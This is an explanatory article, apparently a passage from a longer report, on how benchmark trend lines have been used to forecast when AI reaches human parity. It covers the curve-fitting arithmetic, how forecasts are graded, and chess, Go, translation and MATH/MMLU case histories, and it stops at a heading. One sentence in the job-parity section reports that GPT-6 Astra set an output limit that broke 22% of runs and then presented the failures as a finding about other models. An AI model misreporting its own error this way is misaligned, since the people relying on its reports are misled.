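# How well benchmark trend lines have predicted the date of human parity in AI

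## How is a human-parity date read off a benchmark trend line?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be a few thousand exam questions or several hundred bugs to repair in real software. If people have attempted the same tasks, their score can serve as a threshold, and the parity date is the date on which the best AI score reaches it. Forecasters often estimate this date by extrapolation. They plot past AI scores against time, fit a curve, and extend it until it reaches the human score. *AI in 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes a similar forecast about benchmarks for skills such as writing complex scientific software: "simple extrapolation suggests they will be solved by 2030".

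Forecasters estimate a parity date by fitting a curve to a series of AI scores and solving for the date when the curve crosses the human score.

### The scores, the human baseline and the curve

The trend line is drawn through frontier scores, each the best that any AI system has reached on the benchmark by a given date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of AI test results, takes the running maximum across all models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* by default keeps a model only if it scored strictly higher than every earlier release, then repeats the analysis with other selections, such as the main numbered releases of three large companies. Either way, the scores rise in steps when companies release models, while the curve drawn through them is smooth. All the scores have to come from one version of the test, since a benchmark revision (a change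 to the tasks, answers or scoring) can break the comparison with earlier results. Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompting and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best score. If testers allowed an older model one attempt per task and a newer one a hundred, part of the apparent slope comes from the larger budget.

The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. Passers-by, graduate students and specialists given a week will produce different figures on the same questions, so a baseline means little unless the group is stated. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from the evaluation group METR, the baseline is part of the scale, where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is the level set by human experts. On other benchmarks, the accepted baseline can change after the forecast (baseline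 drift) because it is remeasured, a different group is used or the data ages.

A forecaster makes a trend fit by fitting a curve to past frontier scores and extending it. The curve usually plots scores against time, but it can instead plot them against compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes six ways to predict a benchmark score from time or compute. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly to the scores, and the other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score.

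Let S₀ be the latest frontier score, H the human baseline and t the number of years since the latest score. On a straight line the score gains m points every year:

S(t) = S₀ + m·t, which reaches H at t = (H − S₀) / m

A percentage cannot rise past 100, however, and gains tend to shrink as a benchmark runs out of easy questions. The logit scale allows for this. It replaces a percentage p, written as a fraction, with ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. An S-shaped curve becomes a straight line on that scale, with a slope k:

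logit(S(t)) = logit(S₀) + k·t, which reaches H at t = (logit(H) − logit(S₀)) / k

Exponential growth suits quantities without a ceiling. If a quantity X, now at X₀, doubles every D years, then D is its doubling time and

X(t) = X₀·2^(t/D), which reaches H at t = D·log₂(H/X₀)

The best-known use of this third curve in AI is for the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A hypothetical horizon of one hour that doubles every six months would reach an eight-hour working day after three doublings, or a year and a half. Reaching sixteen hours would take one more doubling, or another six months.

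### A worked example

Suppose the frontier score on an invented benchmark was 40% a year ago and is 55% today, and the human baseline is 85%. The straight line rises 15 points a year, so it covers the remaining 30 points in 30/15 = 2.0 years. On the logit scale, the two scores are −0.405 and 0.201, so the slope is 0.606 a year. The baseline is 1.735, and the remaining distance of 1.534 takes 1.534/0.606 = 2.5 years. With a baseline of 90%, the straight line gives 35/15 = 2.3 years and the logit line gives 1.996/0.606 = 3.3 years.

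| Curve | Score in 1 year | Score in 2 years | Years to parity at 85% | Years to parity at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 70% | 85% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Logit line | 69% | 80% | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Five extra points on the human side delay the straight-line date by four months and the logit date by nine. The choice of curve makes a difference of six months at the lower baseline and nearly a year at the higher one. A forecaster who changes both goes from 2.0 years to 3.3 without having learned anything new about AI. (An exponential through the same two scores would pass 100% in under two years, which is why it makes a poor choice for percentages.)

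Small errors in the scores can also shift the date. If today's result had been 53% instead of 55%, the straight line would have given 2.5 years instead of 2.0, and the logit line 3.1 instead of 2.5. Guessing can shift the date too, because random answers on a four-option multiple-choice test earn 25% on average. Epoch AI corrects for this on one benchmark by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, the invented scores of 40%, 55% and 85% become 20%, 40% and 80%. The straight-line date stays at 2.0 years, but the logit date falls from 2.5 to 1.8.

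The two curves can give very different dates when scores are close to zero. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) pointed out that for tasks current systems do very badly, a linear extrapolation might put saturation decades or even centuries away, although benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines. If a benchmark's scores were 1% and 2% a year apart and the human baseline were 85%, the straight line would reach the baseline 83 years after the second score, and the logit line would reach it after 8. Erdil concluded that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, and that for other tasks forecasters do better to reason from how hard the task is.

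A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* sets the threshold at 90%. If the human baseline is higher than that, the trend line crosses it in the range where the benchmark measures worst.

It is often impossible to tell from past scores which curve is right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper on time horizons, had only 12 frontier models to work with. A two-parameter exponential fitted them very well (R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit), and METR judged that more complex curves would probably overfit. METR also acknowledged that the early part of an S-curve, before it levels off, looks very much like an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) found that an S-shaped version of its own model had by far the lowest error on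 the observed data. Both results measure only how well a curve fits past data. A backtest is a harder test, in which the analyst fits a method to data up to some past date and scores its forecasts on later data. But the analyst already knows the outcome and can tune the method to it, so a good backtest is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand.

Some forecasters extend a capability index, a single scale of general ability estimated from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and models the score as an S-curve in C − D. In the simplest form of this approach, a human score of H corresponds to a capability of D + logit(H)/α, and the parity date is when the index reaches that level. The index need not flatten as benchmark scores approach their maximum. Epoch AI found that the top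 score on its own index had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But the approach still requires a human score on some benchmark, and human performance may correspond to a different index level on each one.

### Parity dates, score forecasts and expert opinion

Two other kinds of forecast are easily mistaken for a parity date read off a trend line: predictions of the score on a fixed date, and predictions based on judgement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey whose forecasts were of both kinds. In it, 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median for RE-Bench was 1.1, from a starting point of about 0.6, which implies that AI would pass the expert level of 1 before the end of the year. Some respondents used past rates of improvement, and others admitted to naive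 guesses.

A human-parity date can also come from expert judgement, with no trend line and often no benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, treats expert surveys and trend extrapolation as separate methods with separate weaknesses. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had given in 2022. Its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year gap shows how much a survey date depends on the wording of the question, whereas a trend line at least has a numerical threshold.

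Forecasters can still test a trend line before its parity date by comparing actual scores with the ones it predicts along the way. In the invented example, both curves predict a frontier score of about 70% after one year, so a score of 62% would count against both. At 70%, the forecaster could not tell which curve was better until the second year, when they are five points apart. Dividing the error in the predicted score by the line's slope converts it to time. If the line rises 15 points a year, a five-point shortfall means progress is four months behind the forecast.

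### Grading a date

A grader needs a record of the trend and the threshold from before the outcome, because otherwise the forecaster could choose whichever curve happened to work. Most of the other rules come from *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that checked 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects, all with lead times of ten years or more. The signed error is the actual date minus the predicted date, so a positive figure means that the forecaster expected the event too soon. The absolute error drops the sign. A forecast succeeds if the event falls within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave an explicit range, the event must fall within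 that range instead.

Suppose parity in the invented example, with the 85% baseline, arrives after 28 months. The straight line gave 24 months, which was too early, with an error of +4 months, or 17% of the lead time. The logit line gave just over 30 months, which was too late, with an error of about −2 months, or 8%. Both pass the 30% test, but the test is strict for short lead times. At 24 months it allows an error of about seven months either way, and because the frontier moves only when someone releases a model, one delayed release can determine whether the forecast passes.

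It makes sense to judge a forecast's error relative to its lead time, because a six-month miss is large for a forecast made one year ahead and small for one made twenty years ahead. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Mullins found no such effect of lead time among forecasts of ten years or more, but did find an effect of method, with 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeding, compared with 16% of those from experts. That comparison is weaker than it looks because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study.

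A prediction interval is a range of dates or scores that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A single hit or miss is little evidence of whether that probability is right, but over many forecasts, 90% intervals should contain the outcome about nine times in ten. A forecaster whose 90% intervals contain it only half the time is overconfident. Intervals for dates are lopsided because the time to parity is the remaining gap divided by the yearly gain. If the true gain in the example is anywhere from 10 to 20 points a year, the straight line reaches 85% between 1.5 and 3.0 years from now, which is up to half a year earlier or a full year later than the central estimate of two years.

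Forecasts whose dates have not yet arrived need separate treatment. Mullins included only forecasts old enough to judge, but an AI forecast can be proved wrong before its date. If someone predicts parity for 2030 and it arrives in 2026, the error is already known. A collection that includes such cases but leaves out the 2030 forecasts that are still open will make forecasters look too cautious. It is safer to select forecasts by predicted date, grade all those due by the cut-off, and list the rest as open, with any early crossings marked. If a predicted date has passed without a crossing, the forecast is off by at least the time since that date.

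A forecast can be graded before its target date arrives. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared events with the group's own published scenario by estimating a pace of progress, where 1 means on schedule. It estimated a pace of roughly 0.65 on quantitative measures, or 0.75 when averaging over individual predictions instead of categories. In the invented example, a score of 65% after one year would be a gain of 10 points instead of the 15 projected by the straight line, a pace of two thirds. If that pace held, parity would come after three years instead of two.

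### Benchmark parity and job parity

Reaching the human baseline means that an AI system scores as well as a stated group of people on a particular set of tasks. Occupations involve much more than those tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, notes that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. Even within computer work, benchmark designers favour tasks they can grade easily. The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, above the expert level, but Epoch AI cautions that this does not make AI research automatable, because the benchmark's tasks are clean and give quick feedback, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. Sarma and colleagues also describe gaps between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary work and when it affects the economy.

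To measure part of the gap directly, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standard for employees. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but in the article's words "a 65% score is still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, and none met the employee standard. Models may reach parity in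 a job one task at a time. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

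## Did the early trend lines for chess, Go and translation give the right dates?

The early trend line for chess gave a nearly correct date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil projected that a computer would overtake the world chess champion in 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. A similar line for Go pointed to the early 2020s, but a computer beat the top-ranked player in 2017. A line for machine translation reaches its threshold in about 2028, so it is too early to judge that date.

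### Chess

Chess federations rank players by Elo ratings, which they calculate from the results of games. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.50. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. If E is the stronger player's expected score, the rating lead d is 400·log₁₀(E/(1−E)), or about 174 times the logit of E. Elo is therefore already a logit scale, and a straight line drawn on it has no upper limit. Human ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

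Kurzweil made the forecast in *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote between 1986 and 1989. According to *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002), he reasoned that computers were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human rating was essentially fixed, so the two would cross in 1998. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (1999) also attributes the year 1998 to the book, but both accounts were written after the match. In a magazine column in early 1993, Kurzweil gave the looser deadline of the end of the decade, but included the two ratings behind it, 2400 for the leading machine in 1990 and 2800 for the champion. At 45 points a year, the 400-point gap would close in 8.9 years, at about the end of 1998.

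The slope fits the longer history of chess programs. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought, the strongest chess computer of the time, described that history in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. MacHack-6 reached the average tournament standard, about 1500, in 1966. A Northwestern University program passed 2000 in 1979, the special-purpose machine Belle passed 2200 in 1983, and Deep Thought was rated 2552 by the summer of 1990. Those figures imply gains of 38, 50 and 50 points a year over the three intervals, and 44 a year overall. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, plotted a steady rise from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year.

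Faster hardware explains most of this regularity. Chess programs search a tree of possible moves and replies, and Hsu and colleagues reported that each extra half-move of depth, called a ply, added about 200 rating points. An extra ply also multiplies the number of positions to examine by about six, provided the program skips branches that cannot affect its choice. A machine that searches r times as many positions should therefore gain roughly

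200 × ln(r) / ln(6) points

Under this formula, Elo rises in a straight line when speed grows exponentially. A gain of 45 points a year requires about 50% more positions each year. Moravec estimated that search increased ten-millionfold over the 41 years, or about 48% a year. By the formula, that increase accounts for 1,800 points, nearly all of the actual rise of about 1,900. The close match is partly a coincidence, because programmers also improved how their programs scored positions and added libraries of openings and endings.

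Hsu and the rest of the Deep Thought team used the same relation to make a much bolder forecast. Their next machine would be more than 1,000 times faster, which by the formula would add about 770 points. They projected a rating of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought's recent performances and 500 above Kasparov's record. They believed that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger and that, with other planned improvements, it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

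Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. The team had worded its forecast of 1992 as an optimistic date, so the five-year error overstates how wrong its central expectation was. The delay fairly clearly came from the chip the forecast depended on, which did not yet exist. Hsu later wrote in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that the main design work began in 1992, the first release chip came in 1995 and the second in 1997. The winning machine had 480 of these chips instead of the 1,000 planned in 1990 (Hsu 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

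The projected rating was probably too high as well. A 500-point lead would give an expected score of 0.95 per game, or 5.7 points out of six. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. Six games are far too few to measure a rating, and the machine was smaller than the one projected, but the result gives no sign of the overwhelming superiority the team expected.

Forecasts based on judgement in the same years were wrong in both directions. Asked in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, Kasparov answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. According to Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer world champion within four years. His forecast was about three years too early.

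### Go

Bostrom (2014) noted in *Superintelligence* that the Zen series of Go programs had reached the rank of 6 dan, the level of a very strong amateur, in fast games by 2012. Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year, and Bostrom wrote that if that rate continued, they might beat the human world champion "in about a decade".

That means about 2024 counting from the book's publication, or 2022 counting from the 2012 rating. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, according to *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, a history of computer Go used to illustrate how quickly AI can advance. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance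 range in Go*. The forecast was five to seven years too late if the threshold is Ke Jie's defeat, or six to eight if it is Lee's.

Bostrom's forecast for Go depended on programs continuing to improve by one dan a year, and that rate did not continue. He also gave a starting rank without placing the champion on the same scale. Amateur and professional dan ranks are separate systems, and the steps between professional ranks are smaller. At one dan a year, programs would have reached the champion's level in 2022 if the champion stood ten amateur grades above Zen, but in 2016 if the gap was four grades. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how much of the error came from the assumed rate and how much from the size of the gap.

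The data on Go were also thin. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace's 2013 report on how fast algorithms improve, compiled estimates of Go programs' strength from two sources. One was David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program. AI Impacts notes that he warned the early figures were poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings until they began playing on an online Go server. Chess programs had been earning tournament ratings for decades. Grace's series gives evidence of how fast Go programs improved but doesn't forecast a date for parity, so there is no forecast error to calculate.

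AlphaGo broke the trend because it was much better than earlier Go programs at evaluating moves and positions. A chess program can evaluate a position fairly well by counting pieces and adding points for good placement. Go has no such simple count, and each position allows many more moves. Zen and its rivals used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move by playing out many partly random games from that point. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added neural networks that suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning. The networks had learned from human games and from millions of games AlphaGo played against itself. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* draws the same contrast between Deep Blue and newer systems that learn by trial and error. The slope of one dan a year measured how fast programmers were improving the older kind of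 program, so it was almost no help in predicting the progress of the new kind.

Bostrom's rate of one dan a year covered only "recent years", when programmers were still learning to exploit Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006. Progress before then had been much slower. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old with an 11-stone advantage. A line fitted to the whole history would have put parity even later than Bostrom did.

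A forecaster who looked beyond Go might have anticipated the break. The article reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016) quotes Bostrom describing AlphaGo's technology as "very much continuous with" several years of earlier development. Neural networks had been improving rapidly at recognising images since 2012, but this didn't affect Go ratings until someone applied the progress to Go. The same article reports that researchers had once expected Go to remain beyond computers for at least another decade. Their judgement, like the trend line, predicted too late a date.

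### Translation

The translation forecast came from Translated, a company in Rome that supplies human translators and sells its own translation software. At a conference in September 2022, its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, presented a chart of how long professionals take to correct machine translations. The company published the forecast that December (Translated, 2022).

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines "time to edit" as the time a translator spends correcting a segment of machine translation divided by the number of words in it. The threshold is one second per word, at which top professionals would spend no longer on machine translation than on a colleague's translation that needs no changes. Translated calls this point "singularity", though the word usually means a runaway acceleration of technology. The data came from more than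 two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, all working in the company's own editing tool.

The company described the decline as surprisingly linear and expected it to reach one second "within the next several years". The Next Web (2023) gave 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds in January 2023, with one second about five years away. Those figures imply a fall of 0.2 seconds a year and parity in about 2028, the same year that Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear* read off Trombetti's chart. Futurism gave seven years and MultiLingual a decade or so. MultiLingual's estimate may be longer because it assumed a slower decline. Its *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* put the decline at just over a tenth of a second a year, but the article's figures of about 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 in 2022 imply nearly twice that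 rate.

Translated suggested that the line was straight because each further step towards human quality needed exponentially more resources, and the industry was supplying them. It cited computing power that doubled every two years, a growing volume of translated text and more efficient algorithms. This resembles the explanation for chess, where exponential growth in speed produced linear growth in ratings. Chess programmers knew roughly how many rating points an extra ply of search added, but nobody had measured how many seconds of editing a doubling of computing power saved.

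Logrus Global, another language company, objected that a straight line was the wrong fit because improvement would get harder as quality rose. The scale supports that objection, since editing time cannot fall below the time it takes to read the text, but a line that drops 0.2 seconds a year from 2 seconds in early 2023 reaches zero in 2033. The trend has to flatten before then, and it could do so above one second as easily as below it.

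Another difficulty is that Translated excluded every sentence that translators left unchanged because, it said, such sentences carry no information about editing time. As machine translation improves, more sentences drop out of the average, leaving only those that still need fixing. The one-second threshold, however, is the time it takes to check a translation that needs no editing, so the average could stay above it even if nearly all the machine's output were perfect. Translated also removed sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, and jobs for large customers, where editing was much faster than average. These choices may be reasonable, but the company made them itself, and its own software had become most translators' preferred engine.

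In November 2024 the company brought the date forward to 2025. Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) announced a new model, and the company expected, "based on early evaluation", that the next version would reach parity. This counts as judgement, since the company cited no trend for the new date. The threshold had also become slightly easier to meet. The comparison was now with a translation delivered by a peer, which no longer had to be good enough to need no editing, and Translated's 2022 figures show about ten errors per thousand words remaining after a top translator's review.

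Translated released the next version in June 2025. *Introducing Lara V2* (2025) reported that three expert linguists preferred its output to the previous model's up to 46% more often. In July 2026, *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reported first place in blind human evaluations and a large speed advantage over general-purpose models, but it gave no editing time and did not claim that the model had reached the threshold. An undated company article, *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, describes the company as still "rapidly approaching" it. Translated had much to gain from announcing that it had reached the threshold and probably would have done so, so the 2025 date looks wrong.

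The 2028 date is still open, with little public evidence of progress towards it. On a decline of 0.2 seconds a year, editing time should now be about 1.2 seconds per word. OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) gave a current figure of about 2 seconds in March 2026. Taken literally, that would mean no improvement in three years, but the article probably repeats the figure from early 2023. (Claims that machine translation already matches human quality rest on different measures.)

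### Why the chess date was better

The table counts errors in whole years where it can, with a plus sign where the predicted date was too early.

| Forecast | Basis | Predicted date | Actual date | Error | Share of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, chess, 1990 | 45 Elo points a year | 1998 | 1997 | −1 year | 13% |
| Hsu and colleagues, chess, 1990 | 200 points per ply, 1,000 times the speed | 1992 at the earliest | 1997 | +5 years | 250% |
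| Adams, chess, 1990 | Judgement | By 1994 | 1997 | +3 years | 75% |
| Bostrom, Go, 2014 | 1 dan a year | About 2024 | 2017 | −7 years | 70% |
| Translated, 2022 | 0.2 seconds a year | About 2028 | Open | – | – |
| Translated, 2024 | Judgement | 2025 | No crossing announced by December 2026 | Probably at least +11 months | Probably at least 80% |

Only Kurzweil's forecast had an error within 30% of its lead time. The open-ended Elo scale helped, since a straight trend line could continue past the champion's rating without flattening. But the scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Go ranks measure playing strength in much the same way and the Go forecast failed.

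Steady growth in hardware seems to have mattered more. Most AI research did not have it. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart of the computing power behind AI research, shows individual programs stuck at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Chess was the main exception, because its prestige led computer companies to lend researchers their most powerful machines and engineers to build special hardware. Chess programs also improved through new methods, such as Deep Thought's technique of searching further wherever there was only one good reply, but these gains did not dwarf those from speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also treated the ratings of the best commercial programs as a straight line, and found no jump equal to ten years or more of normal progress.

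The two chess forecasts of 1990 relied on the same relation between speed and strength, but Kurzweil's, made from outside the laboratory, was far more accurate. The Deep Thought team predicted when a particular machine would be delivered, and to meet that date the machine had to gain 800 rating points in two years, about nine times the historical rate. Kurzweil based his trend line on decades in which other teams had also run late, so it already included ordinary delays.

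Luck played a part in Kurzweil's forecast, but little of it came from his choice of numbers. He used a 2400-rated machine as the frontier when Deep Thought was already at 2552. Starting from Deep Thought's rating and keeping the champion at 2800, the line would have crossed at about the start of 1996. Hsu and colleagues implied a record of about 2900 for Kasparov, which moves the crossing to early 1998. Each version is within about two years of the actual result.

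The date of the match itself, however, depended on IBM's decision to pay for a stronger machine after Kasparov beat an earlier Deep Blue in 1996. AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, a stricter threshold than winning one match. Counting from Moravec's starting point of 1956 gives an end date of about 2005. If IBM had stopped after the 1996 defeat, computers might not have beaten the world champion until then, and Kurzweil's date would have been seven years too early.

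## How did forecasts for the first language-model benchmarks turn out?

Forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated the next year's progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. They expected the best score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. They were closer on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where they expected about 57% and the result was about 68%. A trend line relating MATH scores to model size was just as far off, because it implied that even 40% accuracy would need a model far too big to build. Another trend line, fitted in 2020 to the scores of the language model GPT-3, predicted later models' scores well, but it related scores to computing power and gave no dates.

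### MATH, MMLU and their human scores

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They used it to test language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. A model has to produce the exact final answer, such as a fraction, so guesses are rarely right. The best model they tested scored 6.9%.

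Six university students provided a human baseline for MATH by attempting 20 of its problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%), a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%), and the other four solved between 13 and 18. The date of human parity on MATH therefore depends heavily on which student's score is used as the threshold. The scores are also imprecise, since each problem is worth five percentage points and a score of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 68% and 99%.

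MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, with questions from sources such as practice tests for graduate-school admission. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, gave the main reference scores in 2023: about 25% for random guessing, 44% for GPT-3 when the benchmark appeared in September 2020, and 89.8% for experts. The expert score corresponds to the 95th percentile of human test-takers in each subject, so hardly anyone could reach it alone across all 57.

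### The size trend on MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, after training them on mathematics exercises. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. A fifteenfold increase in size had gained 1.5 points, or about 1.28 points for every tenfold increase. A line through those two models is

score = 6.9 + 1.28 × log₁₀(N / 1.5 billion)

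where N is the number of parameters. Reaching 40% requires another 33.1 points, which takes about 26 tenfold increases and leads to a model with about 10³⁵ parameters. This matches the published figure. "Assuming a log-linear scaling trend", Hendrycks and colleagues wrote, models would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical.

The estimate depended heavily on the choice of curve. A least-squares line through all four GPT-2 models gives about 10³⁶ parameters, while a logit line through the smallest and largest gives about 10¹⁹. Four scores between 5.4% and 6.9% are not enough to tell which is right. But all three estimates were far above GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so the practical conclusion would have been the same.

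On 30 June 2022, researchers at Google announced that their model Minerva had scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. The trend line had required about 23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more parameters to reach 40%. The line was much closer for PaLM, the general-purpose model from which Google built Minerva. It gives 10.2% at 540 billion parameters, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The close match is partly luck, because PaLM had no special training in mathematics and its scores rose about three times as steeply with size as GPT-2's. Still, a bigger model alone would not have reached 40% in 2022.

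The rest of the gain came from better training data and from generating many solutions to each problem. Lewkowycz and colleagues continued training PaLM on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics, keeping the formulas that earlier web collections often lost. That raised the score from 8.8% to 33.6%. They then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Voting works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different ones. Even the smallest Minerva model, with about 8 billion parameters, scored 25.4% with voting, nearly three times the score of the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM.

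Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly made their forecast conditional on only model size changing, and that condition did not hold. They expected large gains to require "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", but Minerva kept PaLM's design and added more suitable training text and a simple vote among its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues' own experiments had given some indication that training data could make a large difference. Training on their mathematics exercises brought a model with 0.1 billion parameters up to the level of one 130 times larger that had not been trained on them.

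Other experiments were a misleading guide to later progress. When the largest GPT-2 model wrote out its working before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because early mistakes caused errors in later steps. Minerva later relied on this technique, which Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested might help once models became more reliable. But a trend line fitted to small models' scores could not reflect the later benefit of a technique that still made those models worse.

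### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor and co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years. Forecasters entered probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both their central estimates and their stated uncertainty.

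These forecasts count as judgement because Hypermind's participants could use any method, including trend extrapolation, expert opinion and past rates of surprise. The platform combined their answers.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |
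| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |

On MATH, AI gained about 7.5 times as many points as the forecasters expected, and on MMLU about 1.8 times as many. Both results were in the far upper tails of the forecast distributions. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH. The two vision results were also near the edges of their distributions, but the forecasters had given those scores a reasonable probability. Only adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures resistance to deliberate deception, improved more slowly than they expected.

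The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low partly because Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts came due. The best score published before then was 6.9%, so if the announcement had come a day later, the forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters' predictions for later years were also far too low. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, and Minerva reached their 2025 level almost three years early. If parity means matching the 40% scored by the weakest student, their forecasts implied it would come around the end of 2024, about two and a half years later than it did.

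Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may have made some of them look more confident than they were. That limit can't explain the whole error. Steinhardt also paid a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool without the limit. Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be higher than Minerva's four years later.

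Machine-learning researchers probably would have done no better in 2021. Steinhardt wrote that year that the forecast of more than 50% by 2025 surprised him because he had expected slower progress, and he thought his colleagues were generally less optimistic than he was. Few of them had recorded predictions, so this comparison rests mostly on his impressions.

### The 2023 round

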